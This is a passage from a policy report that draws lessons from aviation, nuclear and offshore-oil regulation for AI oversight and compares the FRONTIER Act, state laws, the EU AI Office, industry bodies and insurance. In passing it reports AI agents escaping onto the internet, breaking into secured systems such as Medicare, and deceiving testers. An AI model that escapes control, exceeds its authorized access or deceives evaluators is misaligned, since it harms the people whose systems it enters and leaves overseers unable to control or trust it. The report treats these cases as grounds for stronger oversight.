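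The FAA made mistakes of its own. Its managers overruled its technical experts in Boeing's favor on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. Its inspectors often recorded paperwork errors instead of problems that could bring down an airplane. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general also found serious weaknesses. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but the FAA's guidance didn't properly cover adding new technology to an old design. The agency also didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

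The FAA could have grounded the airplane after the Lion Air crash. It estimated then that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing. But it let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and did not ground it until three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. According to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing then improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the FAA's review of the repaired airplane.

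The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, over a thousand times the $12 million it paid in 2015 to settle 13 FAA enforcement investigations and about eleven times the FAA's estimate of the yearly cost of ending delegation. Boeing therefore had a very strong financial reason to get MCAS right. Larger fines would probably have changed little, since its managers didn't believe the system was likely to fail. An outside reviewer could have added a second judgment only if it had seen the evidence.

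### New rules and a missing door plug

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation, but the FAA must now approve the engineers who act for it inside a manufacturer. A manufacturer that interferes with them can face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the airplane's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

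These changes addressed the MAX's design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing workers had removed the panel's four bolts to repair nearby rivets and had never put them back. The board blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision. It also found that the FAA had known for years about problems with Boeing's records and had failed to act on them effectively.

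Since 2019 the FAA had issued every MAX airworthiness certificate itself instead of leaving final approval to Boeing, so its own staff had cleared this airplane to fly. They did not detect that bolts were missing behind a cabin wall. An AI agency that examined only finished models could likewise miss faults that arose during training or in the setup of a test.

After the blowout, the FAA grounded similar airplanes and sent more inspectors to the factories. It sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025). It also capped production at 38 MAX jets a month. Its on-site inspectors would review whether Boeing could safely build more before the agency raised the cap, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

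The cap gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve than the fines did, because each additional airplane it could sell was worth tens of millions of dollars. But the cap had little immediate effect, because investigations and a strike kept output well below 38 a month for much of 2024. Boeing didn't reach the limit until the second quarter of 2025.

### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA first tried to return some certification authority to Boeing in August 2023, but the door plug blowout a few months later stopped the plan. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general later found that the FAA had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections had been increasing, and that the 787 decision was based on only three inspections.

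The second attempt was more careful. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some airplanes in alternate weeks. According to the FAA (2026), quality findings over the next eight months were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has again been allowed to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. The FAA had renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years in May 2025.

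Boeing has regained the routine check on each airplane, but the FAA still approves new designs itself. In August 2026 the agency certified the 737-7, the smallest MAX (Boeing, 2026).

Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing is a sensible way to decide how much to trust the company, and an AI agency could do something similar by running its own safety tests on some models and relying on the company's results for others. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and had strong reason to take special care, and the FAA's announcement gave no counts of faults. Similar results could also mean that both sides missed the same faults.

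### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. AI companies had a similar failure in 2026, when no early warning about OpenAI's escaping agents reached Anthropic.

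By the end of 1979, the nuclear industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and share lessons. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spends about two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, interviews them and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

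INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with other chief executives at an annual meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the people whose opinion matters most in the industry. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, also requires its members to belong to INPO and uses the ratings in setting premiums. Around 2010, INPO spent about $100 million a year, or roughly $1 million per reactor.

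Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why competing pressures didn't wreck this system. Every operator believed that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to help compensate the victims of a serious accident, potentially with $150 million or more per reactor. Each owner therefore had good reason to put pressure on other plants that were careless.

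Rees also argued that peer pressure wasn't enough without the backing of the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. His main example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized its management for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticized the company's leaders directly to its board, and the top executives left. The NRC's power to close a plant made INPO's private criticism much harder to ignore.

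The NRC sets and enforces minimum standards and keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, while INPO presses operators to exceed those standards. NRC staff can read INPO's reports at the plants. An INPO-like body for AI companies would need an agency that could see its findings and act when a company ignored them.

### Plant performance and building costs

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In 1980, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and the fleet produced less than 60 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power. By the early 2000s, automatic shutdowns averaged fewer than one a year and output was about 90 percent of the maximum.

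INPO can't take all the credit for this improvement, because over the same period the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and the electricity market changed. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and the merging of plants under fewer owners to a 10 percent improvement in operating performance. Because INPO keeps its ratings secret, outside researchers can't easily check whether plants improved after bad ratings.

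Both bodies have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had suspected cracks and considered ordering an early shutdown, but let the plant run for several more weeks. Its inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision.

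Critics of nuclear regulation point to the cost of building plants. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that regulators kept changing their requirements while plants were under construction, quadrupling the cost even after adjusting for inflation. Later research suggests that regulation was only part of the problem. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

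Cohen's criticism applies mainly to detailed design rules, not to inspections of working plants. The practical lesson for AI legislators is that changing a requirement halfway through a training run could cost a company far more than announcing the change beforehand. The harm also extends beyond the companies. Where utilities burned coal instead of building reactors, people breathed more polluted air, and the resulting deaths are not counted in accident investigations.

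### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the British North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for repair. Gas leaked and exploded. Two neighboring platforms kept sending oil and gas through the connected pipelines, partly because their managers were reluctant to stop production without their superiors' approval. The fire killed 167 people.

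A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the previous month and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, considered the inspections too superficial to test the platform's safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for developing Britain's oil and gas. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations and moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting production.

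Cullen also wanted operators to stop treating safety as a list of rules to follow. Since the 1990s, each operator has had to write a safety case, a document identifying the hazards that could cause a major accident and showing how the company has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the case, and must submit a revised version before making a major change. The company does most of the analysis because it knows the platform best, and the regulator's job is to find weak points in its argument.

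The industry says it spent about £1 billion on safety improvements soon after the disaster, such as moving emergency valves away from vulnerable places. Much of that spending came before the new law, so it was a response to the accident rather than a cost of the safety case. Britain hasn't had another platform fire on that scale, but such fires were very rare before 1988 too, so their absence can't show how much the new system contributed.

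### Deepwater Horizon

In the United States, by contrast, a single agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their operations for safety until 2010. In the Gulf of Mexico it had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. The Interior Department's inspector general found that inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from the industry. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

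On April 20, 2010, gas rose through a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had just misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. According to the presidential commission that investigated, neither government rules nor industry standards required that test or explained how to interpret it. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved BP's plan for closing the well the same day it received the plan.

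On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were aboard to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day of work through injury. That record reflected accidents such as slips and falls but didn't measure the risk of a blowout. An AI company could likewise have few everyday complaints about its models and still be badly prepared for a catastrophe. Four months before the explosion, another Transocean crew had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in British waters, but the lessons never reached the Deepwater Horizon crew.

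The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) proposed compulsory safety management plans for offshore drilling in 1991. The industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the agency gave way. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government made the plans compulsory. By October 2011 it had also split the MMS into separate agencies for leasing, revenue and safety. A second rule in 2013 required audits by accredited outside auditors and gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work.

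There is little evidence that these audits prevent blowouts. Like the certification of chemical companies, they deal mainly with management procedures, and their effect on such rare events is hard to measure. Although the presidential commission had also recommended an industry safety body modeled partly on INPO but separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, the oil companies created one inside the institute.

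### What the stronger regulators had

The table compares the regulators before the three disasters with the NRC in its later years, when INPO was working beside it:

| | FAA before the MAX crashes | British Department of Energy before Piper Alpha | MMS before Deepwater Horizon | NRC with INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | 47 people in the office overseeing Boeing | Few inspectors, making brief visits | 55 inspectors for about 3,000 Gulf facilities | Resident inspectors, plus visits from other operators' staff |
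| Access | Boeing's staff had no general duty to pass on concerns | Inspectors saw little of how work was done | Mostly permits and site visits | Daily access, and sight of INPO's reports |
| Separate from promoting the industry | Yes, since 1996 | No | No | Yes, since 1975 |
| Use of power to stop work | Grounded the MAX after the second crash | Let Piper Alpha continue after a visit the month before | Approved BP's closing plan in a day | Closed Peach Bottom in 1987 |

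Separating a regulator from the promotion of its industry is the easiest of these protections to write into law, but it isn't enough. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, and the agency's managers still sided with Boeing. The NRC had been separate from the government's nuclear promotion work for four years when Three Mile Island melted down. But the two agencies that still combined regulation and promotion had especially weak inspections, which is a reason not to place an AI regulator in a department that also promotes the industry.

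Expert staff are useful only if they stay independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. INPO, by contrast, deliberately borrows inspectors from other nuclear operators. This works partly because an inspector from another plant has nothing to gain from approving a dangerous one. Borrowing inspectors would be harder to arrange among AI companies, which compete for the same customers.

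The power to stop work matters most before anyone is certain of the danger. The FAA had that power throughout, and its own estimate gave it grounds to act after the Lion Air crash. An AI law could make delay less likely by specifying events that trigger an automatic pause, such as a model escaping its test environment. Officials would then have to justify letting the work continue.

### How far the cases resemble AI

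AI companies compete more directly than American electric utilities did when they created INPO. The utilities mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety lessons without helping a rival. AI companies would have to worry about giving away secrets, and perhaps about antitrust law. The incentive to cooperate is also weaker than it looks. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. A company that prevents one therefore shares the benefit with its rivals and has less reason to pay for prevention. Trout suggests that a specialized insurer owned by the leading developers could help, but expects them to form one only if the government intervenes.

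AI has few leading developers, which makes it more like aircraft manufacturing, where Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners. A regulator can get to know such a company well, but can't shut it down without hurting its customers, its workers and the country's position against foreign rivals. This may partly explain why the FAA gave Boeing so much benefit of the doubt.

AI also changes much faster. Boeing took more than five years to bring the MAX into service, and the airplane will fly for decades, while a company can change an AI model several times in a month. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when they stop being true. They would review slow-changing matters such as management periodically and run new checks after a release or serious incident. The safety case for a British offshore platform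 already works somewhat like this, since a major change to the platform requires a new submission.

A safety case for an oil platform depends on known facts about how often valves fail and how fire spreads. AI companies don't have comparable figures for how often a model will deceive its testers or help someone build a weapon. An agency could still require them to write safety cases, which would at least expose the weak points in their arguments. But its staff would have less evidence for rejecting a case, and a well-written one might persuade them more than it should.

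Aviation regulators can also compare a new risk with a long safety record. American airlines made about 90 million flights and carried 7 billion passengers over roughly a decade with one passenger death, so two crashes of a new model within five months were a clear sign of a problem. AI has no record of catastrophic accidents, which makes it hard to tell whether the risk is rising.

Some AI failures may also be impossible to undo. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country in an afternoon, but no regulator can recall a model's weights once a company has published them or a thief has copied them. For such risks, the agency would need to act before release, when it would have the least evidence.

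### What a list of disasters leaves out

Accident investigators look for warnings that people ignored. They seldom count similar warnings that turned out to be harmless. Boeing's records contained a clear warning about the single sensor, but the thousands of engineers on such a project raise many concerns, and most are not followed by a crash. An agency that had to investigate every concern would be much slower than these cases suggest.

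The House investigators also examined only Boeing's delegation program. They found that it failed badly, but couldn't say whether such programs usually fail. The good safety record of American airlines is weak evidence that delegation works. It covers only accidents on American carriers, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying an American design. The record reflects how well airlines and the FAA manage flights more than how well the FAA checks manufacturers.

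Stein and colleagues compared the designs of nine oversight systems that they hadn't selected for their failures. This doesn't solve the problem either, because they assumed that a system works when it suits the industry's risks and didn't measure how well any of the systems worked.

Regulators' successes are the hardest cases to find. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Her decision became famous only because the drug caused birth defects in countries that had approved it. If every country had refused it, her caution would have looked like an unnecessary delay.

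## The forms of AI oversight now proposed or enacted, compared

As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires an AI company to let an outsider check its safety work. A bill in the House of Representatives would, several states have passed narrower laws, and the European Union already has a regulator with power over the largest models. Other proposals would leave the checking to an industry body or insurers. The plans differ most on who picks the checker and what happens when it finds a fault. The arrangements for certifying chemical plants, breast implants and the 737 MAX were weakest on the same two points.

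### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it:

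| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a yearly auditor |
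| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. The startup in an earlier example, which spends $800 million a year on research and has no sales, would stay in the lowest tier no matter how dangerous its model was. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

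The yearly audit would be a compliance review. The auditor could see unredacted documents and interview staff. Neither the auditor nor the company could hold a financial interest in the other, and the company couldn't make payment depend on the result. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. To keep weak frameworks from passing, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for their contents.

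The licensed verifiers would carry out adequacy reviews. Their work would follow these steps:

1. An organization that wants a license sends the Under Secretary a plan of its tests and methods and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer hires one of the licensed organizations and gives it access to records, systems and staff.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
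4. The company has 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
5. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to report it.

Sending the report to both at once would keep doubts from staying inside the company, as those of Boeing's representatives did. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a result, much as engineering colleges rechecked auditors' work in Gujarat.

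Verifiers apply an unusual standard, under which a company's safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains. Suppose a model is expected to produce $30 billion in benefits and has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple comparison the model would pass. Verifiers may know how to test for dangerous abilities, but they have no agreed way to value a model's benefits, and the company would usually be their best source for that figure.

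The act is also unclear about what happens when a company disagrees with its verifier. A company has to answer each recommendation, but the section on verification doesn't itself oblige the company to carry it out. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is compulsory, so much of the system's force depends on rules that haven't been written. The fines are larger than California's, reaching $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a duty for 100 days could owe $100 million. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for these fines, which offers some protection if federal officials became too close to the companies.

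### Incident reports and emergency orders

The act would give any frontier developer 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model. The act doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff would have had to report the agents they saw on the internet in May. It doesn't require the company to tell the victim. After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the Australian government would have depended on American officials to pass it on.

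Under the other deadline, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

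The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, including one that the company uses only internally. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days and prove that the evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and is renewable. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

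Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to state its reasons for acting against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and the conditions for lifting the order. The order could still have lasted the 18 days that the government kept its controls in place, because the limit is 45 days and, until an order becomes final, courts could intervene only on a constitutional claim.

The act would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent most improvised shutdowns, although officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

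### Weak points in the July text

Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few small testing organizations could survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, so there may be no verifiers without immunity. But immunity also removes one reason for verifiers to be thorough. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that missed a serious fault, but disasters are so rare that a lenient verifier might keep its license for decades.

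Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The act does set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, presumably including an employee, could report a critical safety incident. But the channel doesn't cover ordinary violations, such as a company hiding test results from its auditor, and the act doesn't protect employees from retaliation.

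The Under Secretary's office would sit inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest before Deepwater Horizon. The Secretary would appoint the office's head. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the office would also start without a budget, and CAISI has lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. The paper expresses doubt that a new office would do better.

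The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers. Once a verifier with spare capacity is licensed, the largest companies have a year to hire one, so the first compulsory assessment could come more than 18 months after the act became law. If no qualified organization applied for a license, the hiring requirement would never take effect.

### Trahan's revision

The July act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the act was aimed at. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for people who use AI.

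Trahan's November 19 revision replaces this ceiling with a floor, so it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal act. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes this as "floor preemption." According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

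A floor is harder to apply than a ceiling. If a state demanded faster incident reports but accepted less detailed ones, the courts would have to decide whether its law was more protective, and companies might have to satisfy both systems in the meantime. But a floor would keep Congress from accidentally weakening oversight when it created a federal agency. Under the July text, state duties would have lapsed on enactment, a year or more before the federal audits and verification began.

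Trahan's changes have a better chance now that Democrats have won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. But Obernolte has not signed on, Lau and colleagues report, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Rival plans in Congress

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several competing plans. The most restrictive, a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorization, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models displayed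 this summer. Slow hiring would prolong the pause, since each month of delay in setting up the agency would be another month without new models.

Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, builds on that plan and proposes an independent AI safety agency with compulsory breach reporting. His plan is the closest of these to the agency this report considers, and it would avoid the Commerce Department's conflict of interest. Until federal safeguards are in place, Rep. Ro Khanna of California plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

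Other members would add narrower powers to existing departments. A bill from Rep. Ted Lieu of California would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. That power would not prevent the first catastrophe. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead model testing. Draft text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and defines a frontier model by whether it performs well at tasks that threaten national security, the economy or public health. That definition would cover a dangerous model built with little computing power, but a company might not know whether the law applied to its model until someone had tested it.

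Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington would require prompt reports of incidents such as the loss of control over an AI agent. Her plan, like the FRONTIER Act, would leave companies to manage their own safety but is meant to make their failures visible. Jayapal's plan for federal charters would go much further by requiring companies to get permission to operate.

### State laws

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits from 2028, together require largely the same things as the lowest two tiers of the FRONTIER Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office, something close to a small state agency, in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises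 banks and insurers.

A federal act with the same duties would therefore add little to disclosure or auditing at the companies these states cover. No state yet combines compulsory adequacy reviews with a power to suspend a model, as the FRONTIER Act does. Even if California adopted the shutdown power its governor recommends, the other 49 states would still lack one.

California's legislators have also considered licensing private verifiers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A company could then use its certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Shavell's theory suggests that such a defense would discourage extra care. Published accounts conflict on whether a version of the bill became law. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors'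 misconduct.

Connecticut is taking a more tentative approach by piloting independent verification. The state's broad 2026 AI bill, SB 5, became law although the technology trade group CCIA asked the governor to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports. The pilot could be more useful than its size suggests if officials assigned verifiers to some models at random and compared the results, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat.

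The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some of them as preempted. Although neither measure is a statute, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

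### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers over frontier models than any American body. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply.

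The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

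The EU system leaves the first assessment to the company and doesn't require approval before release, so it is much like the arrangement this report considers, a public agency alongside company self-management. Many developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. A legislature has been able to pass these enforcement powers, but they are only a few months old, so it isn't yet known how much safer they make the models.

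American companies that sell in Europe already bear much of the cost of these duties, so a similar American agency would add less cost. It would also add less benefit, because a fault that the AI Office forced a company to fix would usually be fixed for American users too.

### An industry-funded body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the US Treasury each backed the idea of an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA. Stockbrokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, which examines them and can fine or expel them. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules. An AI version could pay salaries above the federal scale and change its rules faster than a government department. Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, it would have compulsory membership, so a company couldn't gain an advantage by staying out.

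FINRA may work partly because it has so many members. It oversees about 3,200 brokerages, so no single one matters much to its budget, and examiners can judge one firm against hundreds like it. An AI body would have perhaps five important members, each with engineers the body would want to hire. FINRA has still missed large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that examiners had failed to act on warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose scheme cost investors about $7 billion.

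A private oversight body would need government backing to stop a company. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision, because private bodies can't exercise that much government power alone. A private AI body that ordered a company to withdraw a model would face the same objection. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, also relied on a federal agency that could close a plant.

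### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments resemble the duties of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, but the accord is not legally enforceable. A company that hired a lenient auditor or dropped the commitment would face only embarrassment. The accord costs the public almost nothing and adds almost nothing to what a careful company would do anyway. It might still help a future agency, because the companies would already have audit staff and committees.

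Evaluators who work inside a company see things that a verifier with a six-month reporting cycle may miss, such as staff arguing about whether to pause a test. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier more independence than OpenAI's four evaluators have, since the government would get each report at the same time as the company. A law could combine the strengths of both arrangements by requiring verifiers to keep staff on site, as the NRC does at nuclear plants, and to send their reports directly to the agency.

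### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would help with the problem that a company can't lose more than it owns, but only if the cover were large enough. Insurers could also refuse to cover the most careless companies.

In the earlier example, an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and a company with $2.5 billion in assets spends $49 million on care instead of the ideal $99 million. If the law required the company to carry $500 million of insurance on top of its assets, and the insurer could see how careful it was and price the policy accordingly, the company would spend about $54 million. It would need $7.5 billion of insurance to reach $99 million.

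Insurers are unlikely to sell that much cover, as AI companies have nothing comparable to the decades of accident records for American nuclear plants. Even with those records, each nuclear site carries only $500 million of private liability cover, and the law makes all the reactor owners share the cost beyond that. Insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as those from faulty software or data leaks, for which liability is adequate under Shavell's theory. If the leading developers jointly owned an insurer, as Trout suggests, they would share losses and so have the same reason as reactor owners to watch one another.

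The FRONTIER Act doesn't require operators to carry insurance. A later law could require it and give insurers a right to see verifiers' reports, so that a poor report would raise a company's premium even if the agency took no action.

### Four forms side by side

| | Public agency | Licensed verifiers | Industry-funded body | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the companies through fees | Each company pays its own verifier | Member companies | Companies, through premiums |
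| Who chooses the checker | The government | The company, from a licensed list | The industry body | The company picks the insurer, which picks the inspector |
| Expertise | Access to classified information, but public pay limits hiring | Market salaries, but few qualified groups | Market salaries and staff on loan from members | Skilled at pricing risk, with little experience of AI |
| Speed | Slow to hire and write rules | Slow to license, quicker once working | Quick if the members agree | Slow until insurers have data on losses |
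| Risk of capture | Moderate, through shared staff and politics | High if companies can switch verifiers | High, since members fund it and help write the rules | Lower, since a lenient insurer pays for its mistakes |
| Power to stop | Strong if the law grants it | None, apart from referring a case to the government | Possible, with government review | Indirect, by refusing cover the law requires |
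| Cost | $100 million a year in the June draft for CAISI | Roughly $3 million to $60 million a year per company for hands-on tests | About $100 million a year at INPO, over $1 billion at FINRA | Unknown, and mostly premiums |

Of the four forms, only a public agency can stop a model on its own authority, so the other three need one to back them. If a licensed verifier runs the same tests as an agency, the total cost to society is about the same, even if the government spends less. That cost falls only if verifiers work more efficiently or do less.

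### AI Assurance Levels

A law that requires "an audit" could mean a few interviews or a year inside the company. The four levels on which Brundage and colleagues grade audits, the AI Assurance Levels, make the difference explicit:

- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor sees some private information but takes much of the company's account on trust.
- **Level 2** takes longer and covers the company's practices as well as its models, with deeper access and more independent checking of what the company says.
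- **Level 3** requires much more extensive access over a longer period, so that the auditor rarely has to rely on the company's word.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second for the most advanced. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. If a Level 2 audit found that a company was reckless, people would have better reason to believe that finding than if it came from a Level 1 audit. Buyers of secure computer products already use a similar seven-step scale from the Common Criteria, an international standard.

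The FRONTIER Act's rights of access would probably allow a Level 2 audit, because verifiers could ask for records and interviews throughout the year. The Under Secretary would set the act's minimum requirements for assessments and could write the levels into the regulations. If the regulations omitted the levels, two verifiers could do very different amounts of work and both report that a company's safeguards were acceptable, and the company would have an incentive to hire the one that did less.

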